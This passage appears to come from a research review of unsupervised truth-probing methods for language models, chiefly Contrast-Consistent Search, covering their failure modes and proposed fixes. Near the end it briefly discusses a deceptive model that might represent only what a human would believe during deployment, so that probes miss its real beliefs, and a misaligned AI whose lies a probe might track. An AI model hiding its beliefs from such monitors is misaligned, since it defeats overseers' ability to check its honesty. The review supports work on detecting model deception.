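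Marks took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the others, and recorded Llama-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. As one would expect, probes trained with labels could detect the name and the word "not". They could also detect the exclusive-or of the two, which is whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for this combination. Accuracy on held-out statements was perfect or nearly perfect in every case Marks tried. When Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS does with its two halves, linear probes could no longer detect "not" but could still detect the exclusive-or.

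The exclusive-or direction seems to come from something the model learned in training, and not just from a large network containing so many numbers that some direction will fit almost anything. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's parameters, which destroys what it has learned. Probes could still detect the names, because the same token still produces the same starting vector. For the exclusive-or, they did no better than 75%. A probe that detects "Alice or 'not'" has the same accuracy, because "or" and exclusive-or agree in three cases out of four. Marks was not satisfied with any explanation of why training would produce an exclusive-or direction.

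These results make it puzzling that ordinary probes often transfer reasonably well to new kinds of data. If a probe is trained to detect feature *a* using only data where feature *b* is absent, then *a* and the exclusive-or of *a* and *b* always have the same value in training. If the directions for both were equally prominent, logistic regression would use them equally. On data where *b* is present, the two features have opposite values, so the directions' contributions would cancel out and accuracy would fall to 50%. Yet in Marks's tests, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, though transfer from plain statements to negated ones was much worse.

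The most likely reason is that exclusive-or directions are less prominent than the features they combine. Marks found "not" along the first principal component of the activations and the name along the third, while the exclusive-or began to appear only at the sixth. *Compressed Computation* offers a related explanation from a toy network. A linear probe could read both a basic feature and an exclusive-or from the network, but the largest weight it needed was 4 for the basic feature and about 13.3 for the exclusive-or. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it would tend to favour the basic feature.

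This protection does not help CCS much. The basic feature "begins with 'What'" has the same value in both halves of a pair, so it cannot satisfy the consistency loss, and centring has removed the answer word. Combinations of these two features are among the few things left that differ within a pair. Marks's probes learned from labels, so the experiments show that a linear probe can find such combinations, but they don't show that CCS will.

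### How much do the contrast pairs do by themselves?

If the CCS loss does not pick out truth, something else must account for the method's accuracy. As Farquhar and colleagues note, Scott Emmons pointed out in May 2023 that PCA on the differences within contrast pairs is 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. This suggested that most of the accuracy came from the contrast pairs.

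The percentage makes the methods look slightly more alike than they are, because guessing would get 50%. The averages Emmons used were 71.2% for CCS and 69.2% for the PCA variant. Measured from 50%, the PCA variant achieves about 91% of CCS's improvement, so the special loss can still account for only a small part of it.

PCA does not ignore consistency in this setting, however. For a given direction *w*, let *s*⁺ = *w* · *g*⁺ and *s*⁻ = *w* · *g*⁻ be the scores of the two halves of a pair. Both scores average zero because of the centring. PCA looks for the direction where the difference between them varies most, and

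variance of (*s*⁺ − *s*⁻) = average of (*s*⁺)² + average of (*s*⁻)² − 2 × average of *s*⁺*s*⁻

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the total when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. For example, scores of 1 and −1 give 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while scores of 1 and 1 give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Schouten and Bloem credit this decomposition to Nora Belrose and colleagues.

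This complicates an argument that Farquhar and colleagues base on how often CCS and PCA agree. They compared the two methods' answers question by question and found more agreement, in every case, than independent methods with the same accuracies would show. The expected agreement of two independent methods with accuracies *A* and *B* is

*AB* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*)

so two methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of the questions. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the consistency condition doesn't do much, since PCA ignores it entirely. That is true of PCA in general, but PCA on differences within contrast pairs rewards nearly the same things as CCS. Two methods can also agree more than expected simply because they fail on the same hard questions.

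Other results from the same researchers are more persuasive. They compared CCS with PCA and *k*-means clustering across the layers of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using ordinary prompts. Overall, the two simpler methods did at least as well as CCS. In the layer used for the main experiments, they also depended less on the random starting point. If the CCS loss gave an advantage, it should have shown up in this comparison.

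### Many probes or one?

Theorem 1 allows for many different probes with low loss. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger looked for them by training one CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. On UnifiedQA, the first probe trained on all the datasets together was 92% accurate, and the second was 91%. Average accuracy declined only slightly over 20 probes.

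Burns hypothesised that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so that a little extra information would be enough to identify its beliefs. Roger concluded that there were at least 20 candidates, and that the true number was much larger because combinations of good probes are often good too. Even if each combination simply includes or leaves out each of the 20 directions, weighting the included ones equally, there are about a million combinations, and choosing one takes 20 bits.

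Burns replied that 20 directions might not mean 20 different features. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). Any one coordinate is enough to separate the two groups, so there are as many perpendicular probes as coordinates, but they all give the same answers. More generally, many different flat boundaries can separate two groups of points that are far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions.

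Another of Roger's experiments is consistent with this view. Roger took the direction from the average false statement to the average true one and removed it from the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%, whereas removing the direction found by CCS had lowered accuracy by only one point. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature, which CCS locates imperfectly. But commenters pointed out that the result may largely follow from linear algebra. Removing the direction between the two averages makes them coincide, which leaves a linear probe with little information to tell true statements from false ones, even if the original data contained several separate clues.

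The experiments therefore show that CCS does not find a uniquely good direction, which is a narrower conclusion than either side drew. This alone doesn't show that the alternative directions represent different things. As Burns noted, what matters is whether the probes give different answers to particular questions, and their average accuracies don't measure this. Two probes with 90% accuracy could disagree on as many as 20% of the questions or on none.

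### What the loss actually rewards

To describe the CCS loss more exactly, Fry and colleagues replaced it with a *midpoint-displacement* loss, which uses the midpoint between the two activations in each pair and the step from one to the other. According to Schouten and Bloem, Fry and colleagues argue that CCS makes a trade-off between the probe's angle to the midpoints and its angle to the steps. A single number in the new loss controls this trade-off. One setting produced a probe with weights very similar to those of CCS, while another gave higher test accuracy, so the trade-off in CCS is not the best one even for accuracy on the tasks they tried.

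Schouten and Bloem also tested their explanation that the confidence loss steers probes towards directions of large variation. On film reviews, probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of largest variation in the activations (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Probes trained only for consistency had almost no component along the directions of largest variation. The confidence loss has the drawback of favouring large variation even when the feature of interest varies little.

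Schouten and Bloem instead measure consistency relative to variation. Let *V* be the variance of *s*⁺ plus the variance of *s*⁻, and let *K* be the average of *s*⁺*s*⁻, which is negative when the two halves tend to have opposite scores. The variance of the sum *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ is *V* + 2*K*, and the variance of the difference is *V* − 2*K*. PCA on the differences maximises *V* − 2*K*, so a direction can score highly just because *V* is large. Schouten and Bloem's first method subtracts *V* and maximises −2*K*. Their second minimises the ratio (*V* + 2*K*)/*V*. The table shows all three criteria for some invented directions.

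| Direction | *V* | *K* | PCA: highest *V* − 2*K* | Subtraction: highest −2*K* | Ratio: lowest (*V* + 2*K*)/*V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: opposite scores of 1 and −1 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise: the halves vary independently | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| First word combined with answer: opposite scores of 2 and −2 | 8 | −4 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

If the only alternative to truth is noise, PCA picks the noise and both new methods pick truth. But if the model also encodes a combination of the first word and the answer more strongly than truth, the subtraction method picks that combination. The ratio method scores the combination and truth equally, as expected from Theorem 1. Measuring consistency more accurately helps keep a probe from picking noise, but not from picking another feature that is as consistent as truth.

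Both methods solve eigenvalue problems, a standard calculation that finds the best direction exactly and ranks the others, so they need no gradient descent or random starting point. In tests on nine datasets, they matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS was reliable. Elsewhere their accuracy generally fell between the best and worst CCS runs. They sometimes beat PCA by a wide margin. On Amazon reviews, using the activation of the full stop after the answer, PCA was right 53% of the time and both new methods 93%.

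The ranking also lets researchers look for several features at once. Schouten and Bloem used statements about which country a city is in, varying the country and whether the statement was negated. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second showed whether the statement would be true without the negation, and the third showed whether there was a negation. The first is the exclusive-or of the other two, up to a choice of sign, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth. The model does store this exclusive-or along its own direction, and the combination is obviously useful.

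Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal use such reversals to test CCS itself. Their extension, Polarity-Aware CCS, uses matched pairs of harmful and safe sentences to check whether a model's representations remain consistent when a statement's polarity is inverted. Failing this test would be evidence against a probe, but a pass would be harder to interpret because a representation of harmfulness could also reverse reliably between the paired sentences.

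Each direction in Schouten and Bloem's ranking has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the two halves of each pair contrast along it. For Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the others, which suggests that the pairs differed mainly in one feature. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS gave unreliable results. Schouten and Bloem argue that the contrast pairs in these datasets do not isolate a single feature, so different CCS runs may find different features.

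This can also happen without anyone inserting a distraction, as it did with COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects. Two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second direction identified the plausible answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs (68%). They could recognise the first direction by reading examples, but they needed the dataset's labels to confirm that the second one tracked the right answers.

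## What do these probes find when another feature stands out more than truth?

When another feature stands out more than truth in a model's activations, CCS and similar methods often find that feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by adding irrelevant words or a character's opinion to the text and checking what the probes had learned. The effect was strong in some models and weak in others, and a later group could not reproduce part of it.

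Farquhar and colleagues had been fairly optimistic about CCS before they looked into it more closely, one of them, Vikrant Varma, said in a July 2024 talk. They tested three models: T5-11B (2020), an 11-billion-parameter model that Burns and colleagues had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL (2022), a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla (2022), an autoregressive model with 70 billion parameters. All three are much weaker than current models.

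Each experiment compared an ordinary prompt with a modified one. For both prompts, the researchers trained CCS probes and also used PCA on the differences within contrast pairs, *k*-means, and logistic regression with labels. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which determine, for example, a CCS probe's starting point. They reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the one with the lowest loss.

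### Banana and Shed

The simplest test used film reviews. Each ordinary prompt gives a review and then states that its sentiment is "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of both prompts in a random half of the contrast pairs, and "Shed" to the prompts in the other half. Since the words had nothing to do with the reviews, a probe that detected them would be right about the sentiment only half the time.

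On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompt, but their accuracy fell to 50% when "Banana" or "Shed" was added. PCA and *k*-means instead separated the two words with high accuracy. The CCS results depended on the seed, and many of the 50 probes, but not all, separated the words perfectly. This can happen because the combination of the added word and the answer word satisfies the CCS loss as well as truth does, so keeping the run with the lowest loss would not reliably give a probe for sentiment.

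The model still encoded the reviews' sentiment. In a plot of the three directions of largest variation, the points formed clear groups by added word and less distinct groups by sentiment.

The probes did not always pick up the added words. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts sorted by topic, the right answer accounted for more of the variation in Chinchilla's activations than the added word did. PCA and *k*-means still found the right answer, while CCS found it in some runs and the added word in others. The added words also had less effect on probes of T5-FLAN-XXL, perhaps because that model was trained to follow instructions, though some CCS probes still picked them up. On T5-11B, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance on DBpedia. Logistic regression could solve the task, which suggests that the information was present but not prominent. However, Farquhar and colleagues measured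 logistic regression on the examples it had trained on, which weakens the comparison.

### Alice states her opinion

Real datasets often contain people's opinions, so the next experiment used an opinion instead of "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." Alice's verdict, which the researchers chose at random, came after the review. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

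On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. This time almost all the CCS runs had the same result. The problem appeared in every layer the researchers tried, and the results were similar for T5-11B and for the other datasets. A single mention of Alice's view was enough to produce the effect in these two models, but T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her view several times.

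Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probes may only detect whether two words match, a much simpler feature than the model's representation of what Alice believes. If Alice says "positive", the half of the pair that ends in "positive" contains a match and the half that ends in "negative" doesn't. The reverse holds if she says "negative". A probe that gives matching texts a probability of 1 and the others 0 will therefore reproduce Alice's verdict on every review without representing anyone's beliefs.

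The wording could also explain why a probe reproduces Alice's verdict. Because everyone copies Alice, the model may predict that "I think it is" will end with the word she used, and the probe could be detecting whether the last word matches that prediction. In any of these cases, the probe fails to classify the review, but only in the first would it be a probe for someone else's beliefs.

### Alice implies her opinion

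To rule out a simple match between words, Farquhar and colleagues wrote a prompt in which Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to choose which of two topics a DBpedia text was about. The prompt first showed Alice answering three examples, correctly for an album and wrongly for two companies. It described her as an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "Company" and would keep doing so. Half of the texts the probes had to classify were about companies.

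On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on the other topics. A generally bad probe would have done poorly on those too. PCA and *k*-means mostly gave the right answer even for companies, although a plot of the activations showed that they could have split the data by Alice's preference instead.

The prompt makes this result hard to interpret too. Its last line is 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"', which is a claim about Alice, not the topic. If Alice would avoid the word "Company", the sentence in which she picks the wrong topic is true. The probes that matched her answer may therefore have classified the sentence correctly, but they would still mislead a user who wanted to know the topic and didn't notice the difference.

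The effect was also limited to one of the three models. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate with both prompts. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on three other models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. CCS was highly accurate, and they could not reproduce the effect. The evidence that CCS picks up implied opinions therefore comes from about half of the probes from one model.

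### Three ways to ask a question

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose, without planting any feature. All three presented a question from TruthfulQA with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true. The first added nothing more. The second told the model to take the question literally and avoid common myths. The third gave the same instructions to a "Professor Smith", using text that Lin and colleagues had found to improve models' answers.

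On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave the lowest accuracy, especially for PCA and *k*-means. The pattern was less consistent on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B stayed mostly near chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to read the question literally should not affect a method that detects what a model knows.

Laurito and colleagues provide evidence against the objection that the instruction makes the model evaluate the answers more carefully, and that the probe is therefore right to change. They used similar prompts with Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, on a dataset of claims that includes common misconceptions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

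| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

Logistic regression did equally well with all three prompts, so the information needed to judge the claims was about equally available each time. The wording seems to have changed how much that information stood out. Someone using these methods without labels would not know that the plain prompt, which seems the most neutral, was the worst.

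### Statements and their negations

CCS can also fail on short factual sentences that contain no distraction. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested supervised probes and CCS on LLaMA 30b, a model from early 2023 with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers.

They started with 6,084 labelled statements that Azaria and Mitchell had collected about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. One false example is "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." They also used 10,000 statements about capitals. Probes trained with labels on all the subjects but one were generally accurate on the remaining subject. They then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, for example turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracies across three layers.

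| Test statements | Probes trained without negated statements | Probes also trained on negated statements from the other subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | – |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | – |
| Negated companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes in the last column were trained on the original version of every statement they were tested on, and on hundreds of negated statements about the other subject, but they did only slightly better than guessing. Before that extra training, most probes did worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have been right on only about 18% of the negated facts, so the word did affect the probes' answers, but not in the right way. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

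Training with labels had not prevented this failure, and CCS, which doesn't use labels, did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann used each statement and its negation as a contrast pair, which is closer to the idea behind CCS than the film reviews in the original experiments. The loss was low with all the settings they tried, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The table shows the results for probes with one hidden layer of 100 units, whose decision boundaries can be curved.

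| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output for original statements | Average output for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

Only about half of the original statements are true, so an average output of 0.99 means the layer 56 probe marked almost all of them true, including the false ones. The probe had learned to detect negation, which is the shortcut that centring should remove, and the preprint gave the impression that centring had failed altogether.

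That claim was too broad because it does not hold for linear probes. After centring, the average activation is the same for original and negated statements, so a linear probe's average score before the sigmoid is also the same for both. The probe therefore cannot put nearly all of one group above the cut-off and nearly all of the other below. A curved boundary can use differences that remain when the averages match. A note in the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024), credits Daniel Filan with pointing out that the linear probes could not separate the two groups.

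The correction makes the linear probes' failure more puzzling. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, reports that their loss was 0.002 to 0.004 and their accuracy 53% to 56%. The probes had found directions that were consistent within pairs but unrelated to both truth and negation. Such directions may fit noise, because there were only a few hundred contrast pairs and each activation contains thousands of numbers.

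The choice of layers may also have contributed. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layer and two others near the end, and a commenter on the shorter version suggested that middle layers are more likely to represent abstract properties. This is plausible, given that Schouten and Bloem got near-perfect results on simple statements using a middle layer of a later Llama model. The failure on LLaMA 30b therefore doesn't show that CCS cannot handle negation. But someone without labels would have seen a very low loss in all three layers and had no sign that the answers were close to random.

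### Why consistency is not enough

Levinstein and Herrmann also made a general argument that did not depend on their choice of layers. Let *x* be a statement and *P*(*x*) any property it might have, such as being commonly believed. The laws of probability guarantee that

Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1

because exactly one of the two descriptions must apply. A probe could therefore give perfectly consistent probabilities for "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". Requiring the probabilities to obey all the other standard laws would rule out some properties but would come nowhere near singling out truth.

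The rule "true and commonly believed" can fail the consistency equation when a probe applies it to both halves of a pair. If the pair concerns an obscure fact, the original statement is true but not commonly believed, and its negation is false, so both get a probability of 0 and the consistency loss is 1. To satisfy the equation, the probe would have to apply a different rule, "false or not commonly believed", to the negation. The rule "believed by most people" is more worrying, because people who believe a statement generally reject its negation. A probe can therefore apply that rule to both halves and satisfy the equation, at least on questions where most people have an opinion.

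They had another concern about reading a probe's outputs as beliefs. If a probe gives two opposite statements probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the CCS loss is 0.16. Changing the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.0001, even if the model is unsure. At best, then, the probe can identify which statements the model takes to be true, but not how confident the model is.

Even an accurate probe may not detect a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone whose uncle always gets stock prices wrong. The person can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when buying stocks. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they propose that an internal pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can sometimes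 misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. They did not conclude that language models lack beliefs. Tracking truth could help a model predict text, and they considered whether models do so an open empirical question.

### Cluster normalization

If a known kind of distraction misleads a probe, one solution is to remove it before training. Laurito and colleagues proposed a way to do this without knowing what the distraction is. Their method, cluster normalization, centres the activations separately within groups of similar questions instead of over the whole dataset:

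1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. The answer word and the truth of the text differ between the halves, so their effects should cancel out, while anything the halves share, such as the word "Banana", remains.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters according to these averages. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. In each cluster, subtract the average "positive" activation from the "positive" halves and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" halves.
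4. Train CCS or PCA on the results.

Suppose one number in the activations is 1 for "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative", and −1 for the other two combinations. Like the combination of "What" and "true", it averages zero over the whole dataset for each answer, so ordinary centring doesn't remove it. If the clusters correspond to the added words, its average for each answer within a cluster is 1 or −1, so subtracting that average removes it.

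| Added word and answer | Original value | After ordinary centring | After cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana", "positive" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Banana", "negative" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Shed", "positive" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Shed", "negative" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference between true and false texts remains as long as each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews. But if the clustering sorted the reviews by sentiment, every "positive" half in one cluster would be true and every "positive" half in the other would be false. Subtracting the averages would remove the difference the probe is supposed to find. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the pair averages containing no information about the right answer. They found that this seemed to hold in practice but thought it needed more study.

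They tested the method on Mistral-7B with film reviews, training 50 probes in each setting. The test activations were centred only in the ordinary way, so the distraction was still present when the probes were tested. The table gives the probes' average accuracy, in percent, at classifying the reviews' sentiment.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalization | Logistic regression with labels |
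|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

When the distraction was random words, cluster normalization closed 59% of the gap between CCS and logistic regression, and 70% of the gap for PCA. The method also helped against random words on five other models from 2023 and 2024. It made almost no difference for PCA when the distraction was Alice's opinion, though PCA had been less affected in the first place.

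Alice's opinion also influenced the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With ordinary centring, only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B reproduced her opinion, but most classified the sentiment with close to chance accuracy. Her opinion seems to have interfered with finding the truth, even though most of the probes didn't track the opinion itself. On other models, the probes often did track it, but less strongly than in the original experiment.

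Cluster normalization did not help with the probes' sensitivity to the choice of prompt. For the plain, literal and professor prompts, it changed CCS's accuracy by at most one point and did not change PCA's. This makes sense, since nobody had added a word or opinion that clustering could isolate. Laurito and colleagues also say that the method cannot distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is imitating would know.

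### Are planted distractions a fair test?

The distractions in these experiments were artificial. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a feature as drastic as "Banana" or "Shed" is unlikely to occur in a real dataset, and that even Alice's stated opinion is rather artificial. Someone preparing data for CCS would not add either, so we can't infer from these failures how often CCS would go wrong on ordinary data.

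But real data can contain prominent patterns that nobody has noticed. The experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice produced one by accident. On T5-11B, CCS was right about 60% of the time on topics other than companies and much more often on companies, whether or not the prompt gave Alice her bias. Farquhar and colleagues think the probe had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else. They had made companies half of the dataset for an unrelated reason, and this alone may have made the category stand out. Schouten and Bloem found another unplanted pattern in COPA, a difference between pleasant and unpleasant answers. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models and found that probes could also pick up political leaning or toxicity, which occur naturally in text, instead of the property specified in the prompt.

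Unnoticed patterns may even explain some of CCS's successes. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, points out that a review containing the word "great" is usually positive. If a model stores the combination of "great" in the review and "positive" in the answer as a separate direction, a linear probe can use such combinations to score well on film reviews without any general representation of truth. This can't be the whole explanation, because probes that Burns and colleagues trained on product reviews also worked on quite different tasks, where words like "great" should be of little use. Still, high accuracy on reviews is weak evidence that a probe has found truth.

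The objection is therefore right about how common the problem is, which planted distractions cannot measure, but it doesn't make CCS safe to use on new questions. Labels let a researcher see when a probe has found the wrong feature, and CCS is meant for questions that have none. Farquhar and colleagues recommend planted distractions as a routine check on new methods, because the researcher knows the correct value of both features and can see which one the probe has found. A method that fails this check is clearly unreliable, but one that passes might still be misled by a pattern nobody thought to plant.

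## Can a probe tell what the model believes from what a person would say?

Nobody has shown that a probe can reliably distinguish a model's own beliefs from its predictions of what a person would say. CCS uses no human labels, so it can't learn people's mistakes from them, but people's opinions flip under negation just as the truth does, so a probe trained without labels can still find those opinions. In December 2022 Burns proposed a way around this that depends on models having only a few truth-like features, an assumption other researchers doubt. In later experiments on models trained to give false answers, probes often recovered the truth, though CCS did worse than probes trained with labels.

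### Burns's plan

Burns had three worries about using CCS on GPT-n, his hypothetical language model that knows far more than people do:

- CCS may be too unreliable. Burns thought that ordinary refinement would fix this.
- GPT-n may know things without representing whether sentences about them are true. Burns expected it to represent this, because doing so would help it predict text.
- GPT-n will presumably represent what a person would say, and CCS may find that instead of GPT-n's own belief.

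The last worry is ARC's human simulator in a new form, already computed by GPT-n and stored where a linear probe can read it.

Burns's answer to this worry has four steps, each of which is a hypothesis:

1. GPT-n consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them, for instance by training one CCS probe and then looking for another with a low loss whose answers are uncorrelated with the first probe's.
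3. One of these features is GPT-n's own belief.
4. A few more constraints, which also need no labels, are enough to identify it.

Burns imagined that after the third step, researchers would need only one to three more bits of information to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

The search for uncorrelated features could miss the one that represents GPT-n's beliefs. Suppose people and GPT-n agree on 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and each answers yes to half of them. The correlation between the two features is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so researchers who have already found the human feature will miss GPT-n's if they accept only features uncorrelated with the first. They would have to search on questions where people and GPT-n often disagree.

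Burns would separate the human feature from GPT-n's belief by using questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The human feature should give these answers a probability of about 50%, while GPT-n's belief should be close to 0% or 100%. A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, especially when someone has deceived them, as in ARC's SmartVault. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion, and the commenter agreed that this might work.

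CCS makes this test harder because, as Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out, its loss rewards confident probabilities even when a model is unsure. If the human feature has a raw score of 0.1 on a question that nobody can answer, the probability is 0.52, but multiplying the probe's weights by 50 raises it to 0.99. Researchers would need to compare raw scores instead of probabilities on hard and easy questions.

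GPT-n might also represent what a misaligned AI would say, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers'. Such an AI could be just as confident as GPT-n on hard questions. Burns suggested studying the questions where the feature for this AI's answers disagrees with the feature for GPT-n's beliefs, since those are the questions where the imagined AI lies. If the imagined AI has to keep track of its lies, the part of the activations that represents its answers should predict those disagreements better than the part that represents GPT-n's beliefs. Burns called these ideas a rough sketch and had not tested them.

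The plan assumes that GPT-n does not try to hide its beliefs. The commenter who had raised the problem of confident but mistaken people also suggested that a deceptive model might represent only what a person would believe while it is deployed. The third step would then fail, because the model's own belief would not be among the candidates.

### How many truth-like features are there?

Burns expected few truth-like features because a model mainly represents what helps it predict text. Information about whether a statement is true, or whether people think it is, often helps with prediction, but information about whether Bill Gates in particular thinks so rarely does unless the prompt mentions him.

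Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, was sceptical because GPT models are good at role-play. A superhuman model might represent hundreds of equally knowledgeable characters with different politics, whose views overlap and conflict. A majority vote among them would not help if the majority were wrong. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might produce a stronger signal than the characters' views, but wanted an experiment to verify this.

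Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument about future AI agents. They expected a superhuman agent to simulate many others, including some as capable as itself. One might be almost identical to the agent but wrong about the question at hand, because imagining that you are wrong is a useful way to reason. Burns's uncertainty test would eliminate the human views but leave those of these simulated agents. The prompt also affects which views stand out, as it did in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Alice's opinions, so a list of features compiled with one prompt may be incomplete. They found it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates, but they tried and failed to think of a property that would identify the model's own.

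A commenter under Burns's post gave a mathematical reason to expect a huge number of truth-like features. Suppose a model stores each of *d* independent facts in its own dimension. The activation for a fact has a 1 in that dimension and 0 everywhere else, and the activation for its negation has a −1 there instead. Any direction whose entries are all 1 or −1 then gives every fact a score of 1 or −1 and its negation the opposite score.

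With three true facts, A, B and C, the activations are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and there are 2³ = 8 such directions.

| Direction | A | B | C | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | true | true | true | 3 |
| (1, 1, −1) | true | true | false | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1) | true | false | true | 2 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | false | true | true | 2 |
| (1, −1, −1) | true | false | false | 1 |
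| (−1, 1, −1) | false | true | false | 1 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | false | false | true | 1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | false | false | false | 0 |

If a probe multiplies any of these directions by 5, it gives each fact and its negation probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, in one order or the other. All eight probes therefore have the same CCS loss, which is nearly zero. (The example leaves out centring. With many facts, centring would have little effect on directions that mark about half of them true.)

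The commenter thought real networks were unlikely to store facts this way, but might store *groups* of facts, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject, or claims that depend on whether climate change is real. To represent truth, a model could then combine the right groups instead of computing truth from scratch. Every other combination would also be a truth-like feature, and unlike a feature that only fits individual facts, it would also apply to new questions in the same groups. Ten independent groups would produce 1,024 combinations, and 100 would produce more than 10³⁰. The commenter expected hundreds of groups.

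Another commenter replied that the number of useful features cannot grow exponentially, because a model cannot usefully compute many more different things than it has parameters. A model with *d* numbers in its activations and a well-chosen number of layers has roughly *d*² log *d* parameters. For *d* = 4,096, this is about 140 million, ignoring constant factors. That is far more candidates than Burns had in mind, but choosing among them takes only 27 bits, compared with 4,096 bits for 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ candidates.

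The two commenters were counting different things. The limit applies to features a model computes separately, while CCS accepts any direction with a low loss, including combinations the model never uses. The smaller number would be the relevant one if researchers could restrict the search to features the model computes, but the first commenter didn't know how to do this. Roger's 20 perpendicular probes don't resolve the question either, because they may all have been reading the same feature.

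The first commenter also suggested a way to avoid choosing. Researchers would start with some obviously good inputs and reject a new one if any consistent feature classifies it differently from them. This would catch every bad input that the model believes is bad, though it would also cause some false alarms. It resembles ARC's idea of rejecting a plan if any of many reporters reports tampering. But in the example above, if A and B are the good inputs, researchers would reject C because the direction (1, 1, −1) separates it from them. They would also reject every other new input, because for each one, some direction would do the same. The suggestion therefore works only if researchers can exclude the implausible features without excluding the right one.

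### Does a language model have its own view?

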